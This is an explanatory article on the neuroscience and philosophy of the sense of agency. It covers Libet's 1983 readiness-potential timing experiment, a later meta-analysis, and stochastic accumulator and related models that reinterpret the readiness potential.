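# The sense of agency and whether it tracks actual choice: neuroscientific accounts and their limits

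## What is the feeling of choosing, and when would it be accurate?

The sense of agency is the experience of producing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, their effects. It accompanies almost everything people do on purpose, though they rarely notice it. Philosophers discussed it long before it had a name. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the French philosopher Maine de Biran with what appears to be the first account of a specific experience of agency, and treats much nineteenth-century writing on "the will" as writing about the same thing. The subject became contentious after 1983, when the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published results suggesting that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person consciously intends it. If that is right, people who feel that they choose what they do may be mistaken. How mistaken they are,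 and about what, depends on what the feeling contains and which meaning of "choice" is used.

### The parts of one action

A woman working at her desk gets too warm, walks to the window and pushes it open. Her experience of doing so has several parts.

A woman pushing a window open first wants to be cooler, and at some point she forms an intention to push. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, illustrate the difference between wants and intentions with a man who lives midway between San Diego and San Francisco and wants to go to a party in each city at the same time. His wants don't settle which party he will go to. Once he decides on San Diego, he has an intention and starts making travel plans. An urge is closer to a want than to an intention, since people often have urges that they intend not to act on. Intentions also differ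 in timing, since the man intends to travel tomorrow, while the woman intends to push now. Laboratory studies of voluntary movement mostly concern intentions to act immediately.

Then her arm moves, and she experiences the movement as something she is doing, with some effort if the frame sticks. The window opens, cool air comes in, and she feels that she caused this too. Perhaps she also has a faint sense that she could have left the window shut or taken off her jumper. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, describes the same elements in a scene where someone wakes to the smell of smoke, strains against a blocked door and has to turn left or right in the corridor. The turn feels "up to you". Some philosophers report finding no such experience when they introspect. Bayne replies that it usually stays at the margins of consciousness, so people could easily have it without noticing.

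In *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency*, Pacherie (2007) treats the sense of agency for an action as a compound of three experiences: that one's intention is causing the movement, that one started it, and that one is controlling it as it goes. A person can lose part of the sense of agency and keep the rest. A man who finds himself in his kitchen may have forgotten why he went there but still know that he meant to go. Pacherie points out that his state is quite unlike that of a sleepwalker who wakes up there.

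Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, sorts experiences of agency by what the person feels in control of: a decision ("I chose this option"), a bodily movement, or an outcome ("I made the light turn on"). In Kong's survey of the field, outcomes dominate the research, movements get moderate attention, and the feeling of having made a decision is "almost absent," even though a person can have that feeling without moving, for instance when deciding to keep quiet. This gap matters because a typical experiment has someone press a key and hear a tone, and its findings about feeling responsible for the tone may not apply to the feeling of having chosen.

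### Agency, ownership and judgement

When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that her own arm is moving, but not that she is moving it. *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (Gallagher, 2000) uses this case, and that of someone pushed from behind, to distinguish the sense of ownership from the sense of agency. Ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing the movement, whether or not it is voluntary. Agency is the sense that I am causing it. In ordinary action the two occur together, so people have no reason to distinguish them. An experimenter can separate them by moving a volunteer's finger with a machine, which preserves the sense of ownership but removes the sense of agency.

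The sense of agency has two levels, which *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) calls the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The feeling registers whether I am the agent, automatically and without concepts. The judgement is a belief about who did it. It rests largely on the feeling, but it also draws on general knowledge and on the circumstances, such as seeing that nobody else is in the room. Suppose a gust pulls the window open just as the woman touches it. She may feel that she opened it, then notice the wind and conclude that she did not.

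The feeling may persist despite her conclusion. Bayne compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. This matters in experiments because a researcher who asks "Did you do that?" collects judgements, and a volunteer can infer the correct answer while the feeling is absent or wrong. It is also an odd question to ask someone who is alone with a button. Many studies therefore measure the feeling indirectly, but it is an open question whether the indirect measure and the spoken answer concern the same thing.

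### Four things that "choice" can mean

An experience has to be about something to be right or wrong, and the feeling of choosing could be right or wrong about at least four facts.

One is *authorship*, meaning that the action came from the agent's own intention and motor system and not from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contrasts a person's choice to pick up a cup of coffee, of which she is the source, with the beating of her heart, which merely happens in her. The woman has authorship of opening the window if she pushed it, but not if a colleague took her hand and pushed with it.

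*Conscious causation* requires that the agent's conscious intention helped bring about the action, which authorship does not guarantee. A driver on a familiar road may signal a left turn without any conscious intention that they can recall, yet people still count such movements as voluntary, as Triggiani and colleagues observe. Some researchers define intentions as conscious states, and by that definition the driver had none. In the more common usage, the driver had an intention but was not aware of it.

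*Responsiveness to reasons* means that the agent would have acted differently had there been good reason to. Had the woman seen a wasps' nest under the sill, she would have left the window shut. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most detailed version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on free will. They apply the test to the process that produced the action, often ordinary deliberation. The agent must be able to understand the reasons that bear on what she does. There must also be at least one possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which she has sufficient reason to do something else and the same process leads her to do it.

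The most demanding sense is *open alternatives*, in which the agent could have done otherwise, right up to the moment of action, given the same past and laws of nature. The usual picture is a forking path, with one past behind the walker and more than one future she can still reach.

An example from the same encyclopedia entry has some of these and lacks others. Luke's agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. One morning he considers going out, decides against it and stays in. Staying in is his own action, and his conscious decision plausibly helped to produce it, so he has authorship and conscious causation. But he lacks responsiveness, because no reason would have made him go out while the phobia was at work. He also had no alternative, with his condition held fixed.

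Luke's case also shows why open alternatives need such a strict definition. Philosophers from Hobbes onwards proposed that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. Luke passes that test even though his phobia makes him unable to leave the house, because in any situation where he chose to go outside, the phobia would no longer be stopping him and he would walk out.

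Responsiveness can survive where open alternatives do not. In a story of Fischer's, built on a pattern that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, a surgeon named Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for Bush, the device would make him decide on Clinton. Jones thinks it over, decides on Clinton by himself, and the device never acts. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he voted as he did because of his own deliberation, and that deliberation, left alone, would have answered to different reasons. (This is why Fischer and Ravizza test the process and not the whole man: with the device in his head, Jones would have voted for Clinton whatever reasons he had.)

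Critics, among them David Widerker and Robert Kane, reply that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the case relies on the unstated assumption that Jones's choice was fixed in advance, and those who think this rules out responsibility will not accept that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones might still have decided on Bush. This objection concerns what the case implies for moral responsibility. It doesn't undermine the distinction between the two senses, because Jones still deliberates in a way that is sensitive to reasons even if everything is fixed.

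*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, nobody ever has open alternatives. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists hold that free will requires only that actions have the right kind of source, such as a process responsive to reasons. Others still require that the agent could have done otherwise, but understand "could" in a weaker sense. *Libertarianism*, which in this debate has nothing to do with politics, is standardly defined as the view that free will is incompatible with determinism and that we have free will (Timpe 2018). Libertarians must therefore hold that determinism is false. The two camps disagree less about responsiveness to reasons, which nearly all libertarians also consider necessary for free will.

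### When a feeling tracks choice

The feeling of choosing *tracks* choice if it is normally present when choice is present and absent when choice is absent. Both conditions matter because a person can feel that she did something she did not do, or do something without feeling that she did it. A feeling that was always present would avoid the second error but carry no information about whether she had chosen. "Normally" allows for occasional failures, which do occur. The feeling also comes in degrees, as it does when riding a horse, so a good match would include feeling less in control when one has less control.

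Because choice has four senses, the feeling of choosing can track one of them and miss another. Suppose the woman has the feeling whenever she opens the window herself and never when somebody else moves her arm. Then it tracks authorship. Suppose also that an unconscious process in her brain produces both the conscious intention and the push, and that the intention does nothing to cause the push. She would have the feeling in exactly the same cases, but conscious causation would be missing every time. Similarly, if determinism is true, there are no open alternatives, yet people still feel that they choose.

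Some of the four senses are easier to test experimentally than others. A researcher can easily vary authorship, by moving a volunteer's hand or letting the volunteer move it, and can just as easily give people better or worse reasons and see whether their choices change. Conscious intention is harder to manipulate because the only direct evidence of it is the person's own report. Researchers cannot vary whether determinism is true, so they cannot compare choices made with and without it.

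Bayne distinguishes between superficial and deep error in experience. Superficial error occurs when the system that produces an experience misfires. William James described a patient with an anaesthetised arm who tries to raise it with his eyes closed while, unknown to him, something holds it down. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised to see that it has not moved. Deep error occurs when the system is working normally, in normal surroundings, and still presents the world as having a feature that it lacks. Some philosophers believe that colour experience is like this. If people experience themselves as having open alternatives and nobody has them, the feeling of choosing is in deep error, even if people can reliably tell their own movements from those a doctor causes. But philosophers dispute whether the experience includes open alternatives, and if it does not, their absence would not make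 it inaccurate.

### Recording the brain

Most of the relevant evidence comes from three recording methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large numbers of neurons produce together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity to within a few millimetres by detecting changes in blood oxygen. This indirect signal usually takes about six seconds to peak, so fMRI is poor at timing events that last only half a second. Single-neuron recording uses very fine electrodes inside the brain to detect the electrical impulses of individual cells, and is precise in both time and place. Researchers do this mainly in monkeys, but also in some people with epilepsy, in whom surgeons have implanted electrodes to find where seizures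 start. In these patients, medical need determines which regions researchers can study.

EEG signals linked to a single movement are usually too small to see, because they amount to a few microvolts against a background that fluctuates by tens of microvolts. Researchers therefore record many repetitions, line them up at a common moment, such as the start of the movement, and average them. Activity that occurs at the same time in every trial remains in the average. Activity unrelated to the movement is positive in some trials and negative in others, so it tends to cancel. Its typical size falls with the square root of the number of trials, so averaging 40 trials reduces a background of 20 microvolts to about 3. However, the average may not resemble any individual trial. If the voltage jumps abruptly in each trial, but at a different moment each time, the average shows a smooth, gradual rise.

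Three regions come up repeatedly. The primary motor cortex is a strip of the brain's surface at the back of the frontal lobe, running from the top of the head down towards the ear. It sends commands through the spinal cord to the muscles on the opposite side of the body. The supplementary motor area (SMA) is in front of it, at the top of the brain and mostly on the inner surfaces where the two hemispheres face each other, and the pre-SMA is just ahead of the SMA. These areas help to prepare and order movements, particularly those that no outside signal prompts. In monkey experiments that Triggiani and colleagues review, neurons in the SMA became active between 3 and 0.6 seconds before the animal reached spontaneously, and most of them did not respond in the same way when the animal moved on cue. The parietal cortex is behind the motor strip, towards the upper back of the head. It combines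 vision and touch with information about where the limbs are, and uses the result to plan movements and track them as they unfold.

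## What did Libet's experiment find?

Until the 1960s, researchers who recorded human brain activity mostly studied reactions to stimuli. Recordings of these reactions are easy to line up for averaging, because the experimenter knows exactly when each stimulus came. Movements that people make whenever they like are harder to study, because the experimenter can't tell that one is coming until the hand moves, and by then the brain activity that led up to it is over.

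### The discovery of the readiness potential

Kornhuber and Deecke (1965), in *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen* ("Changes in brain potentials during voluntary and passive movements in humans"), solved the problem by storing the EEG and the electrical activity of the muscles together on magnetic tape, then analysing the tape backwards from the start of each movement. Deecke recalls in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action* that tape recorders could only rewind at high speed, so the two men took off the reels and put them back the other way round.

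Kornhuber and Deecke recorded 12 healthy students in 94 experiments, with 100 to 500 movements in each. The students made movements such as pressing a key or squeezing a rubber ball, usually at irregular intervals of more than 15 seconds. In the averaged recordings, a slow negative voltage built up before the movement and reached about 10 to 15 microvolts. It began on average 1 to 1.5 seconds before the muscles became active, though this varied between experiments from 0.4 to 4 seconds. They called it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential (RP). It was usually largest over the motor region opposite the moving hand, and it shrank when the students became tired or indifferent. When the experimenter flexed a student's finger by pulling a string, no RP came before the movement. The RP therefore distinguishes movements people make themselves from movements someone else makes for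 them, and authorship depends on that difference.

### How Libet timed the urge to move

Few people would say that they decide to flick a finger a full second before they do it. Libet wanted to know when the conscious wish to move appears. If that wish starts the brain's preparation for the movement, it should come before the readiness potential (RP) or at the same time.

For *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recruited six right-handed college students. Most of one student's data were unusable because her readiness potentials (RPs) were too small and her EEG recordings too poor, so the results come from the other five, who each attended at least six sessions. The student reclined in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light moved around the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock,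 but completed a turn in 2.56 seconds. The scale around it had the usual 60 "seconds", each lasting about 43 milliseconds (ms).

The student waited for the spot to make one full turn and then, whenever she felt like it, abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand. To discourage planning, the experimenters told students "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time". (Three of them received this instruction from the start, the others only in later sessions.) Electrodes on the forearm registered when the muscle became active, which counted as time zero. A few seconds later the student reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move, which gave the W time. The experimenters also described this experience as an "urge", "intention" or "decision", but the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". Each series of 40 movements produced one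 averaged RP and 40 W times.

Libet and colleagues added two kinds of control series. In one, the students reported when they became aware of moving. In the other, they stayed still and reported when they felt a faint electrical pulse, delivered to the back of the hand at an unpredictable time. Since the experimenters knew when each pulse came, they could measure how far off the reports were. The experimenters also used two methods of reporting. The students either read the position off the scale or said whether the spot had stopped before or after the position they remembered. Both methods gave similar results.

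### The timings

On average, the students reported wanting to move 204 ms before the muscle became active, with averages for single series ranging from 54 to 422 ms. They reported the skin pulse 47 ms too early, so Libet and colleagues suggested that the true figure might be nearer 150 ms. The students also reported that they were moving 86 ms before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suspected that people become aware of the outgoing command and not of the movement itself. In three series, students said that some of their movements had surprised them, because they had noticed no urge beforehand.

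The RP began earlier when the students reported some planning. In 12 series they recalled roughly planning some of the 40 movements, typically about a second ahead, and the RP began 1,025 ms before the muscle activity. In the other 25 series they described every movement as spontaneous. The RP began on average 535 ms before the muscle activity in 20 of these series and 270 ms before it in the other five. The gap between the start of the RP and W was therefore about 800 ms in the series with some planning, 343 ms in the 20 spontaneous series with the earlier RP and 87 ms in the other five.

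The averaged RP began before the average W time in all 37 series, but in two of them the difference was less than 20 ms. The size of the gap also depends on how one decides where a slow, noisy curve begins. Libet and colleagues judged this by eye and had a second person check it. They also calculated the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay, which increased the gap of 87 ms to 334 ms. The RP was visible only in the average of 40 trials, so neither method could show when it began in a single trial or whether it came before W in each one.

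### From the timings to a decision by the brain

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. The argument, extended to voluntary action in general, runs as follows.

1. Before a spontaneous movement, the RP begins about 550 ms before the muscle becomes active.
2. People report that they first wanted to move about 200 ms before the muscle becomes active.
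3. These reports are accurate to within a few tens of milliseconds.
4. The start of the RP marks the brain's decision to move.
5. Therefore the brain decides to move about 350 ms before the person is aware of wanting to.
6. If an action starts unconsciously, the person has not consciously chosen to start it.
7. Therefore people do not consciously choose to start these movements.
8. Other voluntary actions start in the same way.
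9. Therefore people do not consciously choose to start their voluntary actions.

The first two steps are measurements. Steps 3, 4, 6 and 8 are assumptions, and the experiment supports them to different degrees.

The skin pulses give some support for the accuracy of the reports (tested in "When do people become aware of intending to act?"). But a pulse is an outside event with a known time, and Libet and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly check the time of an urge. W times were also about 50 ms earlier in sessions where the students had first practised reporting the movement itself, which suggests that the procedure affected the answers.

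Libet and colleagues wrote in their 1983 paper that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act". This is a weaker claim than that the RP marks a decision (tested in "What is the readiness potential?"), since someone can be getting ready to move without having settled when, or even whether, to do it. Libet and colleagues also considered the possibility that fluctuating brain activity commits the brain to moving only when it reaches a threshold, at about the W time. They replied that something would still have to push the activity towards the threshold from the start of the RP, so the act would still begin unconsciously.

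Libet became more confident that his finding generalises (tested in "Do these findings apply to choices made for reasons?"). In 1983 he and his colleagues called the movement "one very limited form" of voluntary act. They extended their conclusion to other spontaneous acts, but said that conscious deliberation beforehand might make a difference. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet proposed that all voluntary acts might follow the same sequence. His main evidence was that the students reported similar W times whether or not they had planned the movement. He therefore separated deliberation, which can go on all day, from the final intention to "act now", which in his view always comes after the RP has begun. He also noted that physicists measured the charge of the electron in one apparatus and rightly applied the result to all electrons. The comparison is weak because electrons are all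 alike, but voluntary acts differ. A woman who opens a window because she is too warm, for example, has a reason that Libet's students lacked. Other researchers had found RPs before people spoke or wrote, but had not asked those people when they became aware of wanting to speak or write.

The remaining assumption, that what starts unconsciously is not consciously chosen, is partly philosophical (see "Does a conscious intention help cause the action?"). The psychologist Max Velmans suggested that a choice that begins unconsciously could still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this. He argued that we do not hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure, and he saw no reason to treat other unconsciously started actions differently. Kornhuber and Deecke, whose discovery Libet had built on, disagreed. Deecke accepts that the movement starts unconsciously but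 thinks Libet took it for granted that nothing unconscious can be free. He adds that the students had made the important decision before the experiment began, when they agreed to follow the instructions.

Even if every step is sound, the argument counts only against conscious causation. The students still authored their movements, which came from their own brains and muscles. The experiment barely tests responsiveness to reasons, because the students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Even if the conscious wish had come first, that would not have shown that the students had open alternatives, because earlier events could still have determined the wish.

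### The veto

Libet thought that consciousness cannot start an action but can still stop it, and he did not conclude that free will is an illusion. The corrected W time is 150 ms before the muscle becomes active. In the last 50 ms, the motor cortex is already activating nerve cells in the spinal cord and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene, which leaves about 100 ms for a conscious veto. On this view, urges "bubble up" unconsciously and the conscious will selects which of them become actions. Libet noted that this suits traditional ethics, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. It also implies that people are responsible for their actions but not for having urges.

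His students did sometimes report an urge that they suppressed. But the equipment used the muscle signal to mark the moment for averaging, and a suppressed movement produces none, so there are no RPs for these cases. In a separate experiment Libet and two colleagues had people prepare to move at a set time and then cancel 100 to 200 ms beforehand. A large RP preceded the cancellation. This suggests that an RP need not end in a movement, but these people were working to a schedule, so the result says little about spontaneous urges. (Later tests of the veto come up in "Can a choice be read from the brain before the person knows it?")

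The veto might also start unconsciously. Libet's earlier work had led him to think that people become aware of something only after about half a second of suitable brain activity. If that applies to the decision to veto, the decision also begins unconsciously, and by his own standard it is not a free choice. He answered that a veto is a control function, unlike merely becoming aware of a wish. He argued that becoming aware of the veto might require preceding brain activity without that activity settling what the person decides. He had no measurements to support this distinction, but argued that no experiment or theory of mind and brain ruled it out.

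Libet considered both determinism and non-determinism unproven. He thought a will not determined by natural laws was at least as good a scientific option as its denial, partly because nearly everyone feels they choose freely.

### Stronger conclusions and a small body of evidence

Others took the results much further, arguing that free will does not exist. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) names the psychologists Daniel Wegner and John Bargh among them. Triggiani and colleagues add popular authors such as Sam Harris, along with newspaper and magazine articles. Drawing this conclusion from Libet's data requires extending the finding to all actions and denying that conscious intentions can affect anything in the last 200 ms before movement.

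To check how reliable the timings were, Braun and colleagues screened 1,621 articles and found 43 suitable studies with 804 participants. Half of the studies had 14 participants or fewer. The table compares their pooled estimates with the 1983 results. For the two intervals involving brain activity, the 1983 figures come from the 20 spontaneous series with the earlier RP.

| Interval | Studies | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) | Libet and colleagues |
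|---|---|---|---|
| Start of brain activity to W time | 6 | 479 ms (344 to 614) | 343 ms |
| Start of brain activity to movement | 6 | 698 ms (409 to 987) | 535 ms |
| W time to movement | 33 | 122 ms (89 to 156) | 204 ms |
| W time to awareness of moving | 23 | 134 ms (111 to 156) | 118 ms |
| Awareness of moving, relative to movement | 33 | 13 ms after (1 to 24) | 86 ms before |

The order that Libet reported holds up, except that people become aware of moving just after the movement starts, not before it. The later W time also leaves less time for a veto, about 70 ms after subtracting Libet's final 50 ms from the pooled 122 ms.

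The gap between brain activity and W time matters most for the argument, but the evidence for it comes from six studies with 53 participants in total. Many researchers who used Libet's clock collected reports without recording brain activity. Six further studies did both but did not publish when the brain activity began. Braun and colleagues asked the researchers for the onset times or the raw data and received neither.

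The six usable studies also differed in how they measured the start of brain activity. Some used the RP, while others used the difference between the two hemispheres, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand. Partly for this reason, Braun and colleagues estimated that the true gap in a comparable new study could lie between 116 and 842 ms. They found signs that small studies with shorter gaps were missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate from 479 to 422 ms. Only one team, Tomáš Dominik and colleagues in 2018, had repeated the whole experiment. According to Triggiani and colleagues, Dominik's participants placed the urge to move about 105 ms later than Libet's had, or roughly 100 ms before the movement.

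## What is the readiness potential?

Libet's argument assumes that the start of the readiness potential (RP) marks the brain's decision to move. For more than 40 years after the RP was discovered, hardly anyone questioned this. Since 2012, a rival explanation has gained support, in which the decision comes near the end of the RP and the slow rise before it results largely from how researchers select and average their recordings.

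### The classical reading

On the classical reading, the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision, then spends a second or so preparing the movement, and the RP is the electrical sign of that preparation. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) identifies three assumptions behind this reading: that the RP comes after the decision, that it reflects a real process that causes the movement, and that its onset is when this process begins. If any of these is false, comparing RP onset with W time does not show that the brain decides first.

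Some evidence supports the classical reading. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018) reviews studies in which the RP changed with the movement that followed. For example, it was larger when people moved an elbow and a finger, together or in sequence, than when they moved only one of them. The RP also has two parts. The early part begins one to two seconds before the movement and comes from the supplementary motor area and neighbouring areas. The late part begins about 400 ms before the movement, rises more steeply and is strongest over the motor cortex on the side opposite the moving hand. We would expect this pattern if the brain first planned a movement in general terms and then prepared the particular limb.

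Other findings are harder to explain. Crayfish show a build-up similar to the readiness potential (RP) one to two seconds before they start walking, although their nervous systems are very different from ours. Some researchers have recorded RPs before decisions that involved no movement. And if an RP is a fixed sequence of preparation, it should predict movements well, but early attempts to detect single RPs as they happened predicted movements only modestly better than chance.

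### A noisy signal and a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene's *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012) takes its alternative from research on perception. A driver unsure whether a dark patch in the fog is a car keeps looking until she has enough evidence to brake. Psychologists model this as a running total of noisy evidence that triggers a response when it reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move, but Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism, and that random fluctuations in its activity largely determine when the movement happens.

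Their model, a *stochastic accumulator*, follows a single quantity, x, which represents how close the motor system is to starting the movement. It begins each trial at zero and changes in every small time step Δt:

change in x = (I − kx) × Δt + c × ξ × √Δt

The constant input, I, raises x at a steady rate. It represents the mild pressure to move at some point, since participants know they can't sit there for ever. The leak, kx, lowers x, and does so faster the higher x is. The noise, ξ, is a random number drawn afresh at every step, as likely to be negative as positive, and c sets its size. When x first reaches the threshold, the brain is committed to moving, and the button press follows about 150 ms later.

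Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, with time in seconds and x in arbitrary units. Without noise, x would rise until the input and the leak balanced, at I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. It would cover 63 per cent of that distance in two seconds and 92 per cent in five, but it would never reach the threshold, so the person would never move.

Noise makes x fluctuate around this resting level, and its standard deviation settles at c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1. The threshold is 0.078 above the resting level, or about 0.8 standard deviations, so an ordinary upward fluctuation is enough to trigger a movement. If crossing the threshold didn't end the trial, x would spend about 22 per cent of its time above it.

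x crosses the threshold at irregular times because nothing in the model sets when it will. The leak halves any fluctuation in about 1.4 seconds, so every few seconds x makes a largely new excursion, which may or may not reach the threshold. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, simulated 10,000 trials with the same values. x crossed the threshold within five seconds in 52.7 per cent of them, but took 28.7 seconds in one trial they show in detail.

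### How averaging produces a ramp

Researchers find the RP by averaging only the stretches of recording that end in a movement. In the model, these are the stretches that end when x reaches the threshold, so x is 0.298 at that moment in every trial. A tenth of a second earlier, x was usually within a few hundredths of that value because it had little time to change. Two seconds earlier, it could have been almost anywhere in its usual range, so the average is much lower. Even earlier, the value of x is almost unrelated to the later crossing, so the average is nearly flat. Over time, the average therefore follows a smooth curve that rises slowly at first and then faster.

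Individual trials need not look like this. In Bogler and colleagues' simulations, x sometimes approached the threshold, fell below zero, and climbed again before crossing the threshold.

The same thing happens with weather records. Suppose someone finds the first day above 30 degrees in each of a hundred summers, lines up the two weeks before each of those days, and averages the temperatures. The average will climb smoothly towards the hot day because warm days tend to follow warm days. Few of those summers will have warmed so steadily, and the day on which the average starts to climb need not have been special in any of them.

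This selection effect requires fluctuations that last for a while. If brain activity at each moment were unrelated to activity the moment before, the average would stay flat until the last instant. Brain activity does fluctuate slowly in both crayfish and people, which could explain why both show a similar build-up.

On this account, the onset of the RP is only the point where a gradually rising average becomes distinguishable from the background, and it doesn't correspond to any event in the individual trials. This helps to explain why Libet and colleagues got such different onsets by eye and by calculation. The model does not cover the last 150 ms before the button press. Schurger and colleagues attribute the activity in that period to carrying out the movement.

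### Testing the accumulator

Schurger and colleagues first had 16 people perform a version of Libet's task, pressing a button with the thumb. They chose the values of I, k and the threshold to match how long participants waited before pressing. With the same values, the simulated average accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the shape of the RP between 3 seconds and 150 ms before the press. Nearby values gave a poorer match. This is better evidence than fitting the model directly to the RP would have been. But they rescaled the simulated curve to the height of the real RP, so they tested only its shape, and many processes can produce a smooth, accelerating curve.

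If the motor system is always fluctuating, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the person isn't about to move. In the second, more demanding test, participants repeated the task, but in some trials a click told them to press the button as quickly as possible. The clicks came at random times, so nobody could prepare for a particular one. Schurger and colleagues found that, in 13 participants, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third, at the same electrodes that showed the RP.

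Participants may have been about to move anyway in those trials, so Schurger and colleagues asked them to say "coincidence" whenever this happened and excluded the trials in which they said it, about 4 per cent of the total. They also considered whether people become readier to move as a trial goes on, which would make fast responses more common late in the trial, but fast and slow responses were spread equally over time. The experiment shows that an RP-like voltage can precede a movement that the person could not have planned, though it doesn't show that the voltage had been fluctuating randomly.

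Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, made the model's noise more realistic. The 2012 model used "white" noise, in which each random number is independent of the last, whereas real brain activity contains large, slow drifts ("pink" noise). The strength of the noise at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β is zero for white noise and larger when slow drifts dominate more. The version that best fitted the waiting times and the RP had a β of 1.4, close to the average of 1.34 in the participants' EEG.

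Schurger also suggested that scalp electrodes might pick up the noisy input to the accumulator rather than x itself, since many more neurons probably share the input. A short wait usually means that the input was strong, so if the RP reflects the input, its early part should be larger before short waits. If the RP reflects x, its early part should be smaller before short waits, because x climbs more steeply then and so starts from a lower level. When Schurger reanalysed the 2012 recordings, the early RP was larger before short waits. The new version of the model also correctly predicted that people would report earlier urges, relative to the movement, after longer waits. Of 14 participants, 13 showed this tendency, but the length of the wait explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in W times.

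The first of these results has not held up so far. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, looked for the difference between short and long waits in new recordings from 20 people and did not find it. Their participants waited only about four seconds on average, compared with seven in the original task, which may have made a difference harder to detect. Even supporters of the accumulator model have not settled which part of it the RP corresponds to.

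### Slow brain waves

Another explanation involves the same selection effect but no accumulator. The brain's voltage drifts up and down in waves that can last more than ten seconds, and the motor system may be slightly more excitable while the voltage is negative. If so, people will tend to move during negative phases, and averaging the recordings before their movements will produce a negative drift, even though the waves occur whether or not anyone moves.

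Armstrong and colleagues review evidence that people tend to move at particular phases of slow brain waves. They note that this correlation can't show whether the waves influence the timing, and suggest shifting the waves with a weak alternating current applied to the scalp to see whether the movements shift too. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that mice pulling a lever for water also favour particular phases, and that brain activity predicted the pulls three to five seconds ahead. In the 2012 accumulator model, only about 14 per cent of a fluctuation remains after four seconds, so if human movements can also be predicted that early, it would point to a slower process.

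The slow-wave idea and the accumulator are compatible, since slow waves could be part of the accumulator's input. But the slow-wave idea has no equations, so its predictions about waiting times and the shape of the RP are less precise than the accumulator's.

### Would a steady rise explain the same data?

Bogler and colleagues argue that the evidence for random fluctuations is weaker than many summaries suggest, though they do not defend Libet's reading. Nobody has measured the fluctuations that are supposed to trigger the movement. Researchers have inferred them because a model that includes them fits the averaged data.

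A model without fluctuations during the trial also fits the data. In the *linear ballistic accumulator*, the signal's starting level and rate of climb are set randomly at the start of each trial. The signal then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 6,000 and the signal starts at 2,000 and gains one unit per millisecond, the movement comes after four seconds. At half that rate, it comes after eight. Bogler and colleagues found that this model produces a realistic spread of waiting times and, after averaging, a good match to the RP. It can also explain the click experiment, because a signal that is closer to the threshold when the click comes has less left to climb.

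In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues argue that late-decision accounts such as the accumulator are simpler than the classical reading, because they don't need to explain a long and variable delay between deciding and moving. This is a fair point against the classical reading, but it doesn't count against the steady rise. As Bogler and colleagues note, a steady-rise model that draws two random numbers per trial is no more complicated than an accumulator that draws thousands.

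Bogler and colleagues also dispute the common description of the accumulator as driven by noise. With the 2012 values, the constant input adds 0.11 to x every second. The noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.1 in one second, but its ups and downs partly cancel over longer periods. On average, by the time x reaches the threshold, the constant input has added 0.7, the leak has removed 0.4 and the noise has contributed nothing. In the 2018 version, the constant input alone would take x past the threshold (0.1/0.6 = 0.167, against a threshold of 0.126). The constant input mainly explains why people move within a reasonable time at all. But it is the same in every trial, so Bogler and colleagues accept that, within the model, only the noise explains why a person moves after three seconds in one trial and twelve in the next.

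Recordings from animals have not settled the matter. Schurger and colleagues' review cites an experiment in which rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons in the rats' motor cortex became steadily more active before the animals gave up, as an accumulator would. Bogler and colleagues reply that the activity that best predicted how long a rat would wait occurred mostly around or even before the start of the trial. That timing fits a process whose outcome is largely fixed early, but it also fits a rat that simply expects a long delay.

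*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) raises a further difficulty. Participants waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead whenever they liked, and in others only when told to. The variability of their EEG across trials fell before both kinds of skip, but it fell more before the freely timed ones. The accumulator model reproduced this only when the researchers made its noise shrink as the movement approached. The 2021 review replies that a change before an event need not be preparation for it. That is true, but something has to reduce the noise, and the original model includes nothing that would.

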